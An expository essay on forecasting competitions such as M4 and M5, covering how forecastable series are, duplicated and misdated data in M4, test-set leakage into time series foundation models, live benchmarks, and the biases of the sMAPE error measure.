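Suppose there are only four waves. If the yearly wave accounts for 85% of the variation in umbrella sales and the other three for 5% each, the entropy is 0.42. If each wave accounts for 25%, the entropy is 1, the maximum. Such a flat spectrum is typical of white noise, a series whose past values don't help predict the next one. Goerg (2012), in *Forecastable Component Analysis (ForeCA)*, proposed this entropy as a measure of how forecastable a series is. Of the three examples in that paper, the daily returns of the S&P 500 share index were the least forecastable and monthly temperatures in Nottingham the most.

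The Wikipedia series had much higher spectral entropy and weaker seasonality than the M4 series. A recurrent neural network won the Wikipedia contest. Fry and Brundage suggested that differences in the data may have been a key reason statistical methods did better in M4 and machine learning did better on Kaggle.

N-BEATS makes this explanation less convincing, because it beat every M4 entry on the same low-entropy data. Later evidence also points against Fry and Brundage's suggestion that irregular series favour neural networks. In *Spectral Predictability as a Fast Reliability Indicator for Time Series Forecasting*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the published errors of 51 models on 28 collections, measuring predictability as 1 minus the spectral entropy. Where predictability was above 0.5, large pretrained models had errors 20% to 60% lower than statistical methods and ordinary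 neural networks. Where it was below 0.2, all kinds of model did about equally badly. The pattern was fairly loose, and the pretrained models differ from the network that won the Wikipedia contest, which learned from the contest's own data.

The Wikipedia contest differed from M4 in other ways that could explain the result. All its series came from one source, and contestants knew which page each series belonged to. Both facts make it easier to learn from many series at once.

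Low spectral entropy also does not always mean that a series is easy to forecast. Goerg defined the measure for stationary series, whose average level and variability stay constant, but many M4 series drift. Share prices, for example, are close to random walks. They move in long swings, so most of their variation comes from the slowest waves and their entropy is low, yet hardly any method can beat the naive forecast. Such drift may explain some of the gap between M4 and the Wikipedia data.

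### Is there a common population of business series?

The M4 organisers maintained that their data represented the business world well. Spiliotis, Kouloumos and colleagues (2020), in *Are forecasting competitions data representative of the reality?*, supported this position by comparing M4 with older collections that researchers had long used as benchmarks. Three of the study's four authors had organised the competition. They found that many of the older collections may deviate from reality. But the study used M4 itself to represent reality, so it shows that the older collections differ from M4, but not whether M4 resembles the data businesses forecast.

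M4 could be unrepresentative despite its size. Chance alone is unlikely to make a sample of 100,000 series differ much from the database it was drawn from. But if the database contains few intermittent series, or the selection rules remove them, drawing more series will not correct the shortage.

Fildes doubted that there is a common population of business series to represent. In *Learning from Forecasting Competitions*, he described two views. On one, a method performs much the same on any large collection of business and economic series. On the other, each organisation has its own customers and processes, so a method that does well on M4 may do badly on that organisation's data. As an illustration, he compared exponential smoothing on M4's daily microeconomic series and on daily data from retailers:

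| | M4 | Retail data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of series | 1,476 | 2,000 |
| Short-term sMAPE of exponential smoothing | 1.665% | 11.1% |
| Improvement over the seasonal naive forecast, one day ahead | 15% | about 27% |

The retail error is almost seven times as large, and exponential smoothing improves more on the naive forecast in the retail data. A retailer could not have predicted the size of the error or the improvement from M4. But ARIMA was more accurate than exponential smoothing and Theta on both collections, so a retailer choosing among these three methods by their M4 accuracy would still have picked the best one.

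Fildes concluded that each organisation should run a competition on its own data and use M4 to decide which methods to include. The later results for N-BEATS support this advice, since the network did well on other collections but needed new training settings for each.

The dispute is partly about what "representative" means. Bojer and Meldgaard plotted the series of M3, M4 and the Kaggle contests by features such as trend, seasonality and entropy, and found that M3 and M4 cover a significant part of the range but have too few irregular and intermittent series. A forecaster can therefore often find M4 series similar to their own. But M4's overall score is an average over all 100,000 series, so it depends on how many there are of each kind, and no single mix suits both a central bank and a supermarket. Fry and Brundage suggested reporting results separately for different types of data, which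 would largely solve this problem.

*The future of forecasting competitions* (2021) recommends varying the countries, industries, frequencies and periods in a competition. It also suggests contests on simulated series, where organisers could control the amount of trend, seasonality and noise to find out under which conditions each method works. Simulated series cannot show how common those conditions are in practice.

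### How a student team found copied data

A team of 24 students and one instructor at the University of Tartu in Estonia entered M4 as part of a seminar. Ingel, Shahroudi and colleagues (2020), in *Correlated daily time series and forecasting in the M4 competition*, describe a method they called the correlator. For each daily series, it works as follows:

1. Take the last 14 days of the series.
2. Compare them with every 14-day segment of every daily series that has at least 14 more days after it.
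3. Find the segment with the highest correlation, and continue only if the correlation is at least 0.9999.
4. Copy the 14 days that follow the segment, and adjust them to the level and variability of the original series.
5. If the resulting forecast varies more than 2.5 times as much as the last 14 days did, reject it and try the next-best segment.

Correlation measures whether two segments rise and fall together, and it ignores their level and scale. The fourth step restores these:

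forecast = (copied value − segment mean) × (SD of the last 14 days / SD of the segment) + mean of the last 14 days

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around their mean. Suppose a shop's last 14 days of umbrella sales have a mean of 200 and an SD of 10, and the matching segment has a mean of 50 and an SD of 2. If the next value after the segment is 53, the forecast is (53 − 50) × 10/2 + 200 = 215.

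The team set such a high threshold because two unrelated segments of only 14 values can easily look alike. The correlator found a match for 518 of the 4,227 daily series, or 12.3%. For the rest, the team used the median of five forecasts, including the naive one. These are the scores on the daily test data:

| Method | Series covered | OWA |
|---|---|---|
| Median of five forecasts | All daily series | 0.995 |
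| Correlator | 518 matched series | 0.092 |
| Correlator where it found a match, median elsewhere | All daily series | 0.903 |

Without the correlator, the team barely beat the naive forecast. On the matched series, the correlator's average sMAPE was only 0.3%.

The team's actual entry scored 0.930 on the daily data because the program had two bugs, one of which left out about half the series. Lowering the threshold to 0.999 would have let the correlator cover 794 series and reduced the daily OWA to 0.863. At 0.99, it would have covered 1,772 series, but its average sMAPE on them would have risen to 2.4%, probably because many of the matches were accidental.

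### Where the matches came from

Some matches use data from the future, because M4's series end at different times. If one series stops in 2010 and a closely related one continues to 2012, the second's training data show what happened to the first after 2010. This is data leakage, because no forecaster in 2010 could have had those values. The students could not avoid it, since the organisers published the starting dates only after the competition.

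However, only 26% of the correlator's forecasts used future data. When the team restricted it to earlier data, the daily OWA worsened from 0.903 to 0.917, so the correlator kept about 85% of its improvement. Even this smaller improvement should hardly be possible in a clean collection, because real events seldom repeat so exactly.

Ingel and colleagues therefore looked for longer matches. They slid the daily series along one another and calculated the correlation over the whole overlap. After removing cases in which a single large jump had produced the correlation, they had 1,004 matched pairs, each consisting of a series and its best match. Most of the overlaps were shorter than 1,000 days, but some ran to about 4,000. The team sorted the pairs into four types and calculated how accurately the matches would have forecast the test data:

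| Type of match | Pairs | OWA |
|---|---|---|
| The end of a series repeats its own beginning | 12 | 0.482 |
| Each series ends the way the other begins | 202 | 0.030 |
| Two series match on the same dates | 23 | 0.202 |
| Two series match on different dates | 767 | 0.166 |

The 202 pairs in the second row look like the same data cut at different points and put back together in a different order. The team could also split one series into three large pieces and rearrange them to match another series almost perfectly. In the largest group, wrong dates are a likely cause. Two of those series are listed with the same start date but become almost identical when one is shifted in time.

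Ingel and colleagues concluded that the source databases probably contained duplicated, rearranged and misdated data. They could not check the original records, and they stated this conclusion more confidently in their paper's discussion section than in its closing section. But data errors are much more plausible than hundreds of real series repeating one another for months or years.

### How far copied data could change the M4 scores

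Daily series make up 4.2% of M4, so the correlator's 0.092 reduction in daily OWA lowers the overall OWA by only about 0.004. Smyl led the runner-up by 0.017, and N-BEATS led Smyl by 0.026, so copied daily data could not account for either lead. The entries in third, fourth and fifth place were 0.001 apart, and an advantage of 0.004 could have changed their order.

The copying is not confined to daily data. The team also ran the correlator on the other frequencies:

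| Frequency | Series with a match | Share of the group | OWA on those series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 178 | 0.8% | 0.444 |
| Quarterly | 450 | 1.9% | 0.128 |
| Monthly | 1,357 | 2.8% | 0.580 |
| Weekly | 7 | 1.9% | 0.360 |
| Daily | 518 | 12.3% | 0.092 |
| Hourly | 25 | 6.0% | 0.028 |

The correlator found matches for 2,535 series, about 2.5% of the collection. The quarterly and hourly matches forecast so well that most are probably copies. Many of the monthly ones are probably accidental, since any two series that rise in a nearly straight line have a correlation close to 1. If the matched series had errors of average size, even perfect forecasts for all of them would lower an overall OWA of 0.82 by only about 0.02.

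A global neural network could in principle learn copied segments during training without anyone intending it. This risk was limited for N-BEATS on the daily data because its training targets came only from about the last 140 days of each series. The weekly, daily and hourly series together contributed only about 0.004 of N-BEATS's 0.026 lead over Smyl.

The copied data matter much more for anyone who uses the daily series alone as a benchmark. On those series, the organisers' benchmark Comb scores an OWA of 0.979, but a method that finds the copies can score 0.85 to 0.90 without being any better at forecasting.

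### Proposed remedies

Ingel and colleagues asked organisers to publish the starting date of every series, so that entrants could avoid using data from the future. This would have prevented about a quarter of the correlator's forecasts, if the dates were right, but it would not have removed the duplicates. Dates also make an anonymous series easier to identify, and an entrant might then be able to look up the test values in a competition like M4, where they already exist.

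Organisers can search for copies before they release the data. *tsdataleaks* (Talagala, 2024) provides a program that compares the end of each training series with every segment in the collection. It reports whether a match is an exact, shifted or rescaled copy, and whether the values that follow would help an entrant. It found seven matches in the yearly series of the 1982 competition, three of which would have helped, so the problem is older than M4. Such a search takes little effort, and organisers could then remove the affected series or keep only one copy of each.

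Nikolopoulos and colleagues proposed a more thorough change, with fewer series, all named and for products and services that the entrants know, and new forecasts every two or three months. No one could copy the values from another series, because they would not exist yet, but entrants would have to keep taking part for much longer.

### M5 as the organisers' response

The organisers designed the next competition, M5, to meet most of the criticisms of M4. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the data, which are the daily sales of 3,049 products in ten American Walmart shops from 2011 to 2016. Adding these sales up by product, department, shop and state gives a hierarchy of 42,840 series. Entrants also received prices, holidays and the days on which shoppers could use food assistance benefits.

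In M5, entrants knew the dates, and the training data for all the series ended on the same day, so entrants could not use one series to learn another's future values. M5 also included the intermittent series that M4 had left out. Theodorou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data*, class 73% of the product-level series as intermittent.

The 5,507 teams on Kaggle had to forecast 28 days. YeonJun Im, an undergraduate in South Korea, won with gradient-boosted trees, the technique that M4's runner-up had used to set its weights. Im trained 220 models on groups of related series and averaged six of them for each forecast. These forecasts were 22.4% better than those of the best benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing. Most of the leading teams whose methods are known used the same kind of trees.

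M5 is strong evidence that machine learning can win on retail data with explanatory variables, but not that it wins easily, since only 415 teams (7.5%) beat the exponential smoothing benchmark.

The results also help assess Fry and Brundage's explanations. Explanatory variables did improve accuracy. Adding promotions and special events reduced the error of one exponential smoothing benchmark by about 6%, and a similar change reduced ARIMA's error by 13%. But exponential smoothing improved mostly in its forecasts of total sales, and hardly at all for individual products.

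As in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the more complex methods, here machine learning, gained least on the most irregular data. The top 50 teams' errors were on average 40% below the benchmark's for total sales, but only about 3% below for individual products, whose sales are much more irregular.

M5 used data from only one retailer, so it lacked M4's breadth. Theodorou and colleagues, who included the M5 organisers, compared its series with those of a grocery chain in Ecuador and a supermarket chain in Greece. They found only small differences in the range of features. But intermittent series made up 25% of the Ecuadorian data and 30% of the Greek data, a much smaller share than in M5. M5's average results therefore give much more weight to intermittent products than averages for either of the other retailers would.

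## What a fixed and public test split leaves out

M4 tested every method on a single stretch of hidden values per series, and the organisers published those values in July 2018. One stretch may favour a method that would lose on another. Researchers can now choose designs that suit the published values, and the pretraining data of a time series foundation model may include the same values or closely related ones. These problems cast much more doubt on the M4 scores published since 2018 than on the competition's own ranking.

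### One forecast origin per series

Suppose a shop's yearly umbrella sales were 100, 110, 121, 130, 141, 133, 122 and 113. They rise for five years and then fall. The naive method and a simple trend method, which extends the latest change in a straight line, both forecast two years ahead from four different origins:

| Forecast origin | Actual values | Naive forecasts | Trend forecasts | Average naive error | Average trend error |
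|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 130, 141 | 121, 121 | 132, 143 | 14.5 | 2.0 |
| Year 4 | 141, 133 | 130, 130 | 139, 148 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Year 5 | 133, 122 | 141, 141 | 152, 163 | 13.5 | 30.0 |
| Year 6 | 122, 113 | 133, 133 | 125, 117 | 15.5 | 3.5 |
| Average | | | | 12.6 | 11.0 |

The trend method is far better while sales are rising, much worse at the peak and far better again a year later. A fixed split uses only one of these rows, and which one depends on when the data end. If the database stops in year 7, the origin is year 5 and the naive method wins easily. With one more year of data, the origin moves to year 6 and the trend method wins.

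Testing from several successive origins is called rolling-origin evaluation. With K origins, the score is the average of the K errors, as in the last row of the table. Tashman (2000) observed that researchers had paid attention to the choice of series and error measure but had not formally analysed how to set up the test. For individual series, Tashman recommended rolling origins, several test periods, and re-estimating the model's coefficients at each new origin. According to documentation from the R Project, which maintains a programming language for statistics, a single outlier or sudden change of level can make a poor model beat a more suitable one when the origin is fixed.

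Testing from rolling origins can take a lot of computing. M4's runner-up needed 32 days of computing to forecast all the series once, so ten origins would take most of a year. Training the model once and moving only the point from which it forecasts takes less time. Short series are a harder problem. Half of M4's yearly series have 29 training values or fewer, and each step back by a full horizon removes six of them.

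Researchers can still test forecasts from earlier origins on M4's long series by withholding the end of the training data. *Foundation or Formula?* did this for its 1,000 monthly series, using three origins, the latest of which was the official one. The entries' published forecasts cover only the official test period, so comparing the entries at other origins requires running their programs again.

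Rolling origins also make a competition more demanding for entrants. *The future of forecasting competitions*, co-written by M4 organisers, warns that more entrants drop out and that anyone who misses the early rounds cannot take part. It suggests that entrants submit their programs instead of forecasts, so that the organisers can run them from as many origins as they like. It recommends moving away from single origins, especially when the series are similar.

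### Why 100,000 series do not replace several origins

With many series, some will be rising at the origin and others falling, so much of the luck averages out. This works only if the series turn at different times. If the series from 1,000 shops all have their origin just before the same recession, the naive method will beat the trend method on nearly all of them, and adding another 1,000 shops from the same year will not change the result.

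A standard formula shows how quickly a shared influence reduces the value of a large sample. For each series, take the difference between two methods' errors. If these differences have an average correlation of ρ across N series, the sample is worth about as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent series. With N = 100,000 and ρ = 0.01, that is only 100. More series bring the number closer to 1/ρ but never above it, whereas test periods from other years lower ρ itself.

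M4 has some protection against an unrepresentative test period because its series end at different times. How much depends on how many test periods fall in the same few years, which researchers can check using the starting dates the organisers released after the competition. M5 had no such protection because all its series shared the same 28 test days, which *The future of forecasting competitions* lists as a drawback. The paper also gives electricity demand as an example where one test week is clearly not enough, because demand follows daily, weekly and yearly cycles.

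Tashman advised competitions to use precisely described groups of series, similar within each group and different between groups. M4 partly follows this advice by grouping series by frequency and subject area. However, these groups do not separate series that end in a boom from series that end in a recession, a difference that could decide which of two methods wins.

### Choosing a design with the test values in view

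Once test values are public, a method can benefit from them without training on them. For example, a team that tries 20 versions of a network, scores each on the test data and publishes the best has used the test values to choose its model.

Part of the gain is luck, though luck adds little on a collection as large as M4. If the 20 versions are equally good and chance alone spreads their OWA scores with a standard deviation of 0.002, the best of them will look about 0.004 better than it is. With 100 versions, the difference would rise only to 0.005.

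A design can also fit the test period more systematically. In the umbrella example with its origin in year 5, anyone who knows that sales fell will prefer a method that flattens its trends. That choice greatly lowers the error on this test but raises it a year later. This can happen without any team intending it. If researchers mainly build on the designs that scored best on M4, the field selects for whatever suits M4's test period, even if every team tunes its own network on separate validation data.

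The M4 organisers conceded that there had been overfitting to M3, but the evidence of overfitting to M4 is circumstantial. The M4 test values are public, many papers use them, and there is no official validation data, so each team must decide how to tune. Brundage welcomed the publication of the test data and the entrants' solutions because it let participants and observers learn from each other, but it also made it possible to tune on the test values.

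Some teams take care to avoid this. *DrafTS* (2026) keeps the last horizon of each training series for validation, as the N-BEATS team had done. It uses this data to choose all the settings and decide when to stop training, and scores the model on the official test data only at the end. As with N-BEATS, outsiders cannot check that the team followed this procedure.

*Beyond Holistic Models* (2026), which scored 27 neural network designs on M4, gives little sign of heavy tuning. On the yearly series, the best design had an OWA of 0.786, worse than the 0.778 that Smyl achieved without seeing the test values and the 0.758 of N-BEATS. Two of the designs scored above 4, so nobody can have adapted them carefully to M4. But most of the 27 are general-purpose networks, not large ensembles built for this competition, so the result does not rule out tuning by teams trying to set a record on M4.

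The organisers could measure the effect directly by drawing a second sample from the database behind M4 and running the published methods on it. If methods developed after 2018 lost much more accuracy relative to Naïve2 than the original entries did, the difference would be a good estimate of how far the later methods had adapted to the public test values. *The future of forecasting competitions* relies on the simpler remedy of holding new competitions often enough that fitting the old data brings little advantage.

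### How pretraining can reveal the test period

Foundation models are pretrained on data from so many sources that information about the test values can reach them, a problem M4's designers did not have to consider. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can happen.

A model can be exposed to test series directly, when its training data include them. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets through the papers on 22 foundation models and found that only 6% had never been used to train any of the models. Teams often train on data that other teams use for testing. For example, two of the models trained on a set of Australian electricity demand series that Chronos and TimesFM used as unseen test data.

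Such overlaps are hard to spot because datasets circulate under several names and in altered form. A widely used archive contains both the Australian series and a dataset called "Elecdemand", which is part of the same data divided by 1,000. Many models rescale their input, which removes the difference between the two versions. Meyer and colleagues mention documented cases, in forecasting and elsewhere, where overlap between training and test data improved test scores by more than 50%.

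Test data can also leak indirectly, even when the training and test sets share no series. A model trained on many share indices through 2020 has learned from the crash at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. When it forecasts another index from February 2020, it may predict a fall that no forecaster could have known about at the time.

Meyer and colleagues report two experiments on this. In the first, Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) forecast the number of passengers on the Madrid metro with a model trained on bus, train and road traffic. The average error fell from 439 when the training series stopped before the test period to 248, or 43% less, when they continued through it, although the training data included no metro figures. This was close to the most favourable case for leakage, because nearly all the training series moved with the target.

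For the second experiment, Meyer and colleagues hid the relevant series among many unrelated ones. They trained a small network on 484 series, of which only seven were share indices, and had it forecast an eighth index, the S&P 500, through the 2020 crash. One version of the training data cut the seven indices off in December 2019 and the other continued them to December 2020:

| Test period | Average error, indices end in 2019 | Average error, indices end in 2020 |
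|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 May 2020 | about 217 | about 190 |
| After 1 May 2020 | 108.7 | 108.3 |

The extra year of data, which supplied less than 1% of the training values, reduced the error by about 12% during the crash and made almost no difference afterwards. This suggests that the network had learned about the crash rather than simply becoming better at forecasting share prices. But the experiment covers one target series and one event, and the network trained with the extra year did better in only eight of ten training runs, so it is better evidence that this kind of leakage can happen than of how large the effect usually is. Meyer and colleagues say that the size of both effects in real foundation models is largely unknown.

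The indirect route is almost impossible to close for M4. All its test values date from before mid-2018, and any model trained on economic data from the years since then was probably also trained on series from the same periods. M4 gives no dates, so a model would have to infer the period from the shape of the series. That should make the advantage smaller than in the Madrid experiment, but nobody seems to have measured it.

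### Which foundation models trained on M4

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, searched the official papers, model descriptions and code repositories of six foundation models for the datasets that each had trained on. For M4 they found:

| Model | M4 groups among the documented training sources |
|---|---|
| Chronos | All six frequencies |
| Moirai 1 | All six frequencies |
| TiRex | All six frequencies |
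| TimesFM 2.0 | All except weekly |
| Moirai 2 | None |
| Kairos | None |

The models in the first four rows can't clearly be described as forecasting M4 "zero-shot", meaning without having trained on it. They may still not have seen the test values, because their developers may have trained them only on the part of each series that M4 released to entrants, as was done with N-BEATS. Li and colleagues warn that their labels do not prove that a model saw them.

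The labels can be wrong in both directions. A "yes" may be too broad, because documentation often names a whole collection of datasets when the developers used only some of them. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence. For example, the Kairos developers say they took real-world data from the training collections of Chronos and Moirai, and the table lists M4 for both. The Kairos team may have left M4 out, but the label alone can't confirm that.

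### TSFMAudit's test for prior exposure

Because documentation is incomplete, Li and colleagues also tried to detect exposure from a model's behaviour. They trained the model a little more on the suspect data and looked at how it changed. They assumed that a model already trained on a dataset would improve quickly while its parameters hardly moved. Low error is poor evidence of exposure, because a smooth seasonal series is easy to forecast even for a model that was never trained on it.

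The audit trains the model for ten passes through the dataset. After each pass it records the loss ℓ, which is the forecast error that training minimises, and the distance w that the parameters have moved from where they started. From these it calculates:

loss reduction: d = (ℓ at the start − ℓ now) / ℓ at the start

adaptation efficiency: a = d / w

Suppose two models both reduce their loss by 20%, but the first model's parameters move by 2 units and the second's by 4. Their efficiencies are 0.10 and 0.05, so the first model is more suspect.

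A model may also learn a dataset quickly because the dataset is easy, so the audit runs the same procedure on four reference forecasters that were not pretrained on time series. Two are small networks that start from random weights, one is a group of statistical methods, and one is a model pretrained on photographs. A logistic regression then uses the differences and ratios between the suspect model's results and those of the references to estimate the probability that the model was exposed to the dataset. To avoid false accusations, Li and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score that any unexposed dataset received during calibration.

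They tried the method on the six models and 137 datasets, with the documentation as the answer key. The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the answer key and 0 for guessing:

| Detection method | Matthews correlation | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Error before any extra training | 0.044 | 0.528 |
| Model's own learning behaviour, no references | 0.032 | 0.539 |
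| TSFMAudit with all four references | 0.125 | 0.603 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of exposed datasets that the audit correctly identifies as exposed and the share of unexposed datasets that it correctly identifies as unexposed, so guessing gives 0.5. TSFMAudit did better than the alternatives but is still a weak detector. Some datasets labeled as unexposed may have been in the training data, which could explain part of its low score.

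Li and colleagues then applied the audit to TIME, a benchmark whose 50 datasets were assembled after the release of the six models. It cleared 292 of the 300 model-dataset pairs (97.3%). They took this as support for the claim that TIME is free of leakage, but an audit that never flagged any pair would have cleared all 300. If TSFMAudit also cleared about 97% of the unexposed datasets in the main experiment, its balanced accuracy of 0.603 there means that it detected only about a quarter of the exposed ones.

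The audit is even less informative about M4. It needs series with at least 152 values and uses at most 50 series per dataset. The median yearly series in M4 has 29 training values and the median quarterly series has 88, so the audit can examine only a few unusually long series from these two groups. For now, the developers' own list of training data is much better evidence than TSFMAudit's result.

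### Newly assembled data: TIME

One remedy is to test on data that no model has seen. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built the TIME benchmark with data from government websites, industrial and academic partners, open repositories and forecasting competitions. They tested 12 foundation models on 98 forecasting tasks drawn from its 50 datasets.

TIME also tests forecasts from several origins instead of one. It reserves a longer stretch at the end of each series and divides it into consecutive windows, each as long as the horizon. A year of daily test data with a horizon of 28 days gives 13 windows. TIME sets the test length to cover complete seasonal cycles and bases each horizon on how people would use the forecasts.

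Much of the work on TIME went into cleaning the data. A program repaired timestamps, replaced extreme outliers and flagged series that were almost constant, nearly identical to others or indistinguishable from random noise. People then decided which of the flagged series to keep, with help from a language model. For example, a high correlation between two car parks might mean one is redundant, but the same correlation is normal between two economic indicators. This cleaning takes far more labour than downloading M4. It also removes some of the irregular data that critics said M4 lacked, so results on TIME may not apply to a company with many erratic series.

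TIME only partly protects against leakage. Its creators say earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used its datasets, but data from an open repository could still have entered a model's training collection. New datasets can also cover old dates. If a test series from 2022 moves together with series that a model trained on, information can still leak indirectly. Meyer and colleagues therefore propose the stricter rule that every test value must be later than the latest training value of any model in the comparison. Now that TIME is public, future models may train on it, so someone will have to keep replacing the data.

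The evidence that TIME is clean is not fully independent either, because Chenghao Liu co-wrote both TIME and TSFMAudit. TIME also discloses that two of its authors work for Datadog, which developed one of the 12 models.

### Forecasts registered before the outcome exists

A stricter remedy is to collect forecasts before the actual values exist. This prevents researchers from training a model on those values or choosing a design to suit them. The idea is old in forecasting. M2 and Google's contest on visits to Wikipedia pages both worked this way, as did M6, which asked for forecasts of financial assets.

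Financial prices suit this kind of contest because new values appear every trading day, but they are a poor replacement for M4's mix of series. Hardly any method beats the naive forecast on share prices, so a ranking based on them is little help in choosing a method to forecast umbrella sales.

*TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform that turns this approach into a permanent benchmark. It began with 186 energy series on electricity demand, generation and prices from Germany, Finland and the United States. Each round works as follows:

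1. The platform publishes the latest 1,000 values of each series.
2. Entrants submit forecasts for the next day in quarter-hour steps, or for the next three days in hourly steps.
3. Registration closes before the first of the values to be forecast exists. For quarter-hourly data, entrants have 14 minutes.
4. When the horizon has passed, the platform calculates each model's MASE.

A new round of each contest starts every day, so the platform also uses rolling origins. It stores every version of the data because electricity companies sometimes correct their figures later. Researchers can therefore check which data were available to a model at the time of its forecast.

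The first published results come from a replay of 2025 rather than from live rounds. The developers let each model enter only from its release date, so it could not have trained on the test values. Models released late in the year faced fewer rounds and different seasons, so their average errors are not directly comparable with those of older models. The platform therefore also ranks models with a chess-style rating, which compares each pair of models only on rounds that both entered.

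Among the models that took part for nearly the whole year, Chronos-Bolt had an average MASE of 0.723, which is 26% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's 0.975. This is good evidence that foundation models can forecast well without any leakage. It is weaker evidence that they are better than older methods, because the only older methods in the published comparison were naive forecasts and simple averages, and it left out exponential smoothing, ARIMA and N-BEATS.

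Live testing has other drawbacks. Someone has to run the data connections every day, and entrants need automatic systems that never miss a deadline. A yearly series with M4's six-year horizon would take six years to score, so live testing suits data that arrive quickly. *TS-Arena* leaves out coal and gas power generation because it is irregular and depends on information that the platform does not yet supply. Adding rounds does not fully solve the problem of shared conditions, since a mild winter affects thousands of rounds at once.

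Past rounds of a live benchmark can also become a fixed test set. *TS-Arena* publishes an archive of its past rounds every quarter so that researchers can test new models quickly. Researchers can then tune and pretrain models on those rounds, as they can on M4, so only the new rounds are fully protected against this.

### The case for fixed splits

Testing a model on a fixed split takes little time. A researcher can download M4, train a small version of N-BEATS in less than two hours and compare its score with those of the 2018 entries on the same values. TIME and *TS-Arena* have no scores for those entries, so neither can show whether a new model improves on Smyl's.

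A fixed collection also leaves researchers less room to choose favourable data, since a team that reports results on all 100,000 M4 series cannot pick only the ones that suit its model. Meyer and colleagues cite Roque and colleagues (2025), who found that a careful choice of just four test datasets could make 46% of the models in their comparison look like the best.

During the competition the split was effectively blind, because the organisers released the test values only after entries had closed. Many of the values were already in public databases, but the missing names and dates made them hard to find. Apart from the small effect of copied series, the main weakness that the split causes in the 2018 ranking is that each series was forecast from only one origin.

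N-BEATS trained only on M4's training data, so reuse of the test split is a fair concern but pretraining is not. For a foundation model, all three problems apply, and they usually make its score look too good, so a poor result on M4 is easier to interpret than a good one. TimesFM-3 did worse on monthly series than the four best entries of 2018. If it saw M4 during pretraining, as its predecessor TimesFM 2.0 apparently did, it would probably trail them by more on unseen data of this kind.

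## How the error measure favours some forecasts

A forecaster who is unsure about the future still has to submit a single number, and the best number depends on how the organisers measure errors. Forecasting a little high can improve the expected sMAPE score, while the median of the possible outcomes gives the best expected MASE score. The two measures probably favour nearly the same forecast on most M4 series, but on very irregular series the best forecasts can be far apart. Point forecasts leave out uncertainty, so M4 also ranked prediction intervals, which matter more for some decisions.

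### The asymmetry of sMAPE

The "symmetric" in sMAPE refers to swapping the forecast and the actual value. An ordinary percentage error changes when the two trade places. sMAPE does not, but it treats high and low forecasts of the same value differently:

| Actual | Forecast | Ordinary percentage error | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 50% | 40% |
| 150 | 100 | 33.3% | 40% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 66.7% |

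If the actual value is 100, forecasts of 150 and 50 are both off by 50, but the low one scores much worse because sMAPE also divides by the forecast. Goodwin and Lawton pointed this out in 1999. Hyndman and Koehler repeated the objection in 2006, adding that sMAPE does not fully solve the problem of values near zero. When the actual value is tiny, a good forecast is tiny too, so the calculation still divides by a very small number. If the actual value is exactly zero, every forecast except zero scores 200%, whether it is 1 or 1,000. M4 avoided this because all its values are positive, but the problem would often arise with spare-parts sales, which are zero in many periods.

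The asymmetry hardly matters for small errors. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 110 scores 9.5% and a forecast of 90 scores 10.5%. The asymmetry also looks more reasonable in terms of ratios, since a forecast of twice the actual value and a forecast of half of it both score 66.7%. Treating those two errors as equally bad makes some sense for a quantity that grows by percentages.

Still, an entrant can sometimes lower the expected sMAPE by raising an uncertain forecast. Castle and colleagues simulated series that vary randomly around a fixed mean and looked for the constant that, added to the naive forecast, gives the lowest average error. Rescaled to a mean of 100, their results are:

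| Standard deviation of the series | Best addition for sMAPE | For ordinary percentage error | For MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.9 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| 20 | +4.0 | −4.4 | −0.1 |
| 50 | +28.7 | −82.0 | −0.3 |

The best amount to add to a forecast under sMAPE is negligible for steady series and large for erratic ones. The ordinary percentage error favours low forecasts, and its bias on the most erratic series is much larger than sMAPE's, so going back to it would not help. Under MASE, forecasts need almost no adjustment.

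### Whether anyone exploits it

Patrick Bower, a supply chain director, called the influence of such asymmetries a myth in a 2025 opinion piece in Foresight. He suspects that few people in sales and marketing know how their company calculates forecast accuracy. Deliberately high forecasts would also leave the company with unsold stock and so hurt its other targets. About 20 years earlier, Bower had led a team of consultants that analysed demand at several businesses. All the businesses forecast too high, whichever accuracy measure they used. He attributed this mainly to optimism about marketing plans. Where staff did manipulate a forecast, they had other motives, such as protecting a budget or putting off bad news.

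Bower may well be right that in most companies optimism explains more of the overforecasting than the arithmetic of the error measure does. But his evidence is one consultant's recollection, and he does not compare how much companies using different error measures overforecast, which would reveal any effect of the measure.

His argument also concerns people rather than programs. Training a neural network on sMAPE adjusts its weights to lower sMAPE, so if higher forecasts lower it, the forecasts will rise without anyone intending it. The asymmetry could therefore affect a competition between programs even if no sales manager has ever exploited it.

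### One future, several best forecasts

The asymmetry of sMAPE is one case of a general problem. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting explained in 2011 that even a forecaster who knows the exact probability of every outcome must forecast a different summary of those outcomes, such as the mean or the median, depending on which error measure is used. Stephan Kolassa made the same argument in a 2020 commentary on M4.

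Suppose a shop sells 10 umbrellas in a dry week and 60 in a wet one, and next week has a 60% chance of being dry. The median is 10, because the chance of selling 10 is more than half. The mean is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 30. These are the average errors of three possible forecasts:

| Forecast | Absolute error | Squared error | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1,000 | 57.1% |
| 30 | 24 | 600 | 86.7% |
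| 60 | 30 | 1,500 | 85.7% |

A forecast of 10 is right in a dry week and misses by 50 in a wet one. Since the chance of a wet week is 0.4, its average absolute error is 0.4 × 50 = 20. A forecast of 30 misses by 20 or by 30, for an average of 24. With squared errors, 30 scores better than 10, because the miss of 50 counts as 2,500. Under sMAPE, 10 scores best, and 60 scores slightly better than 30.

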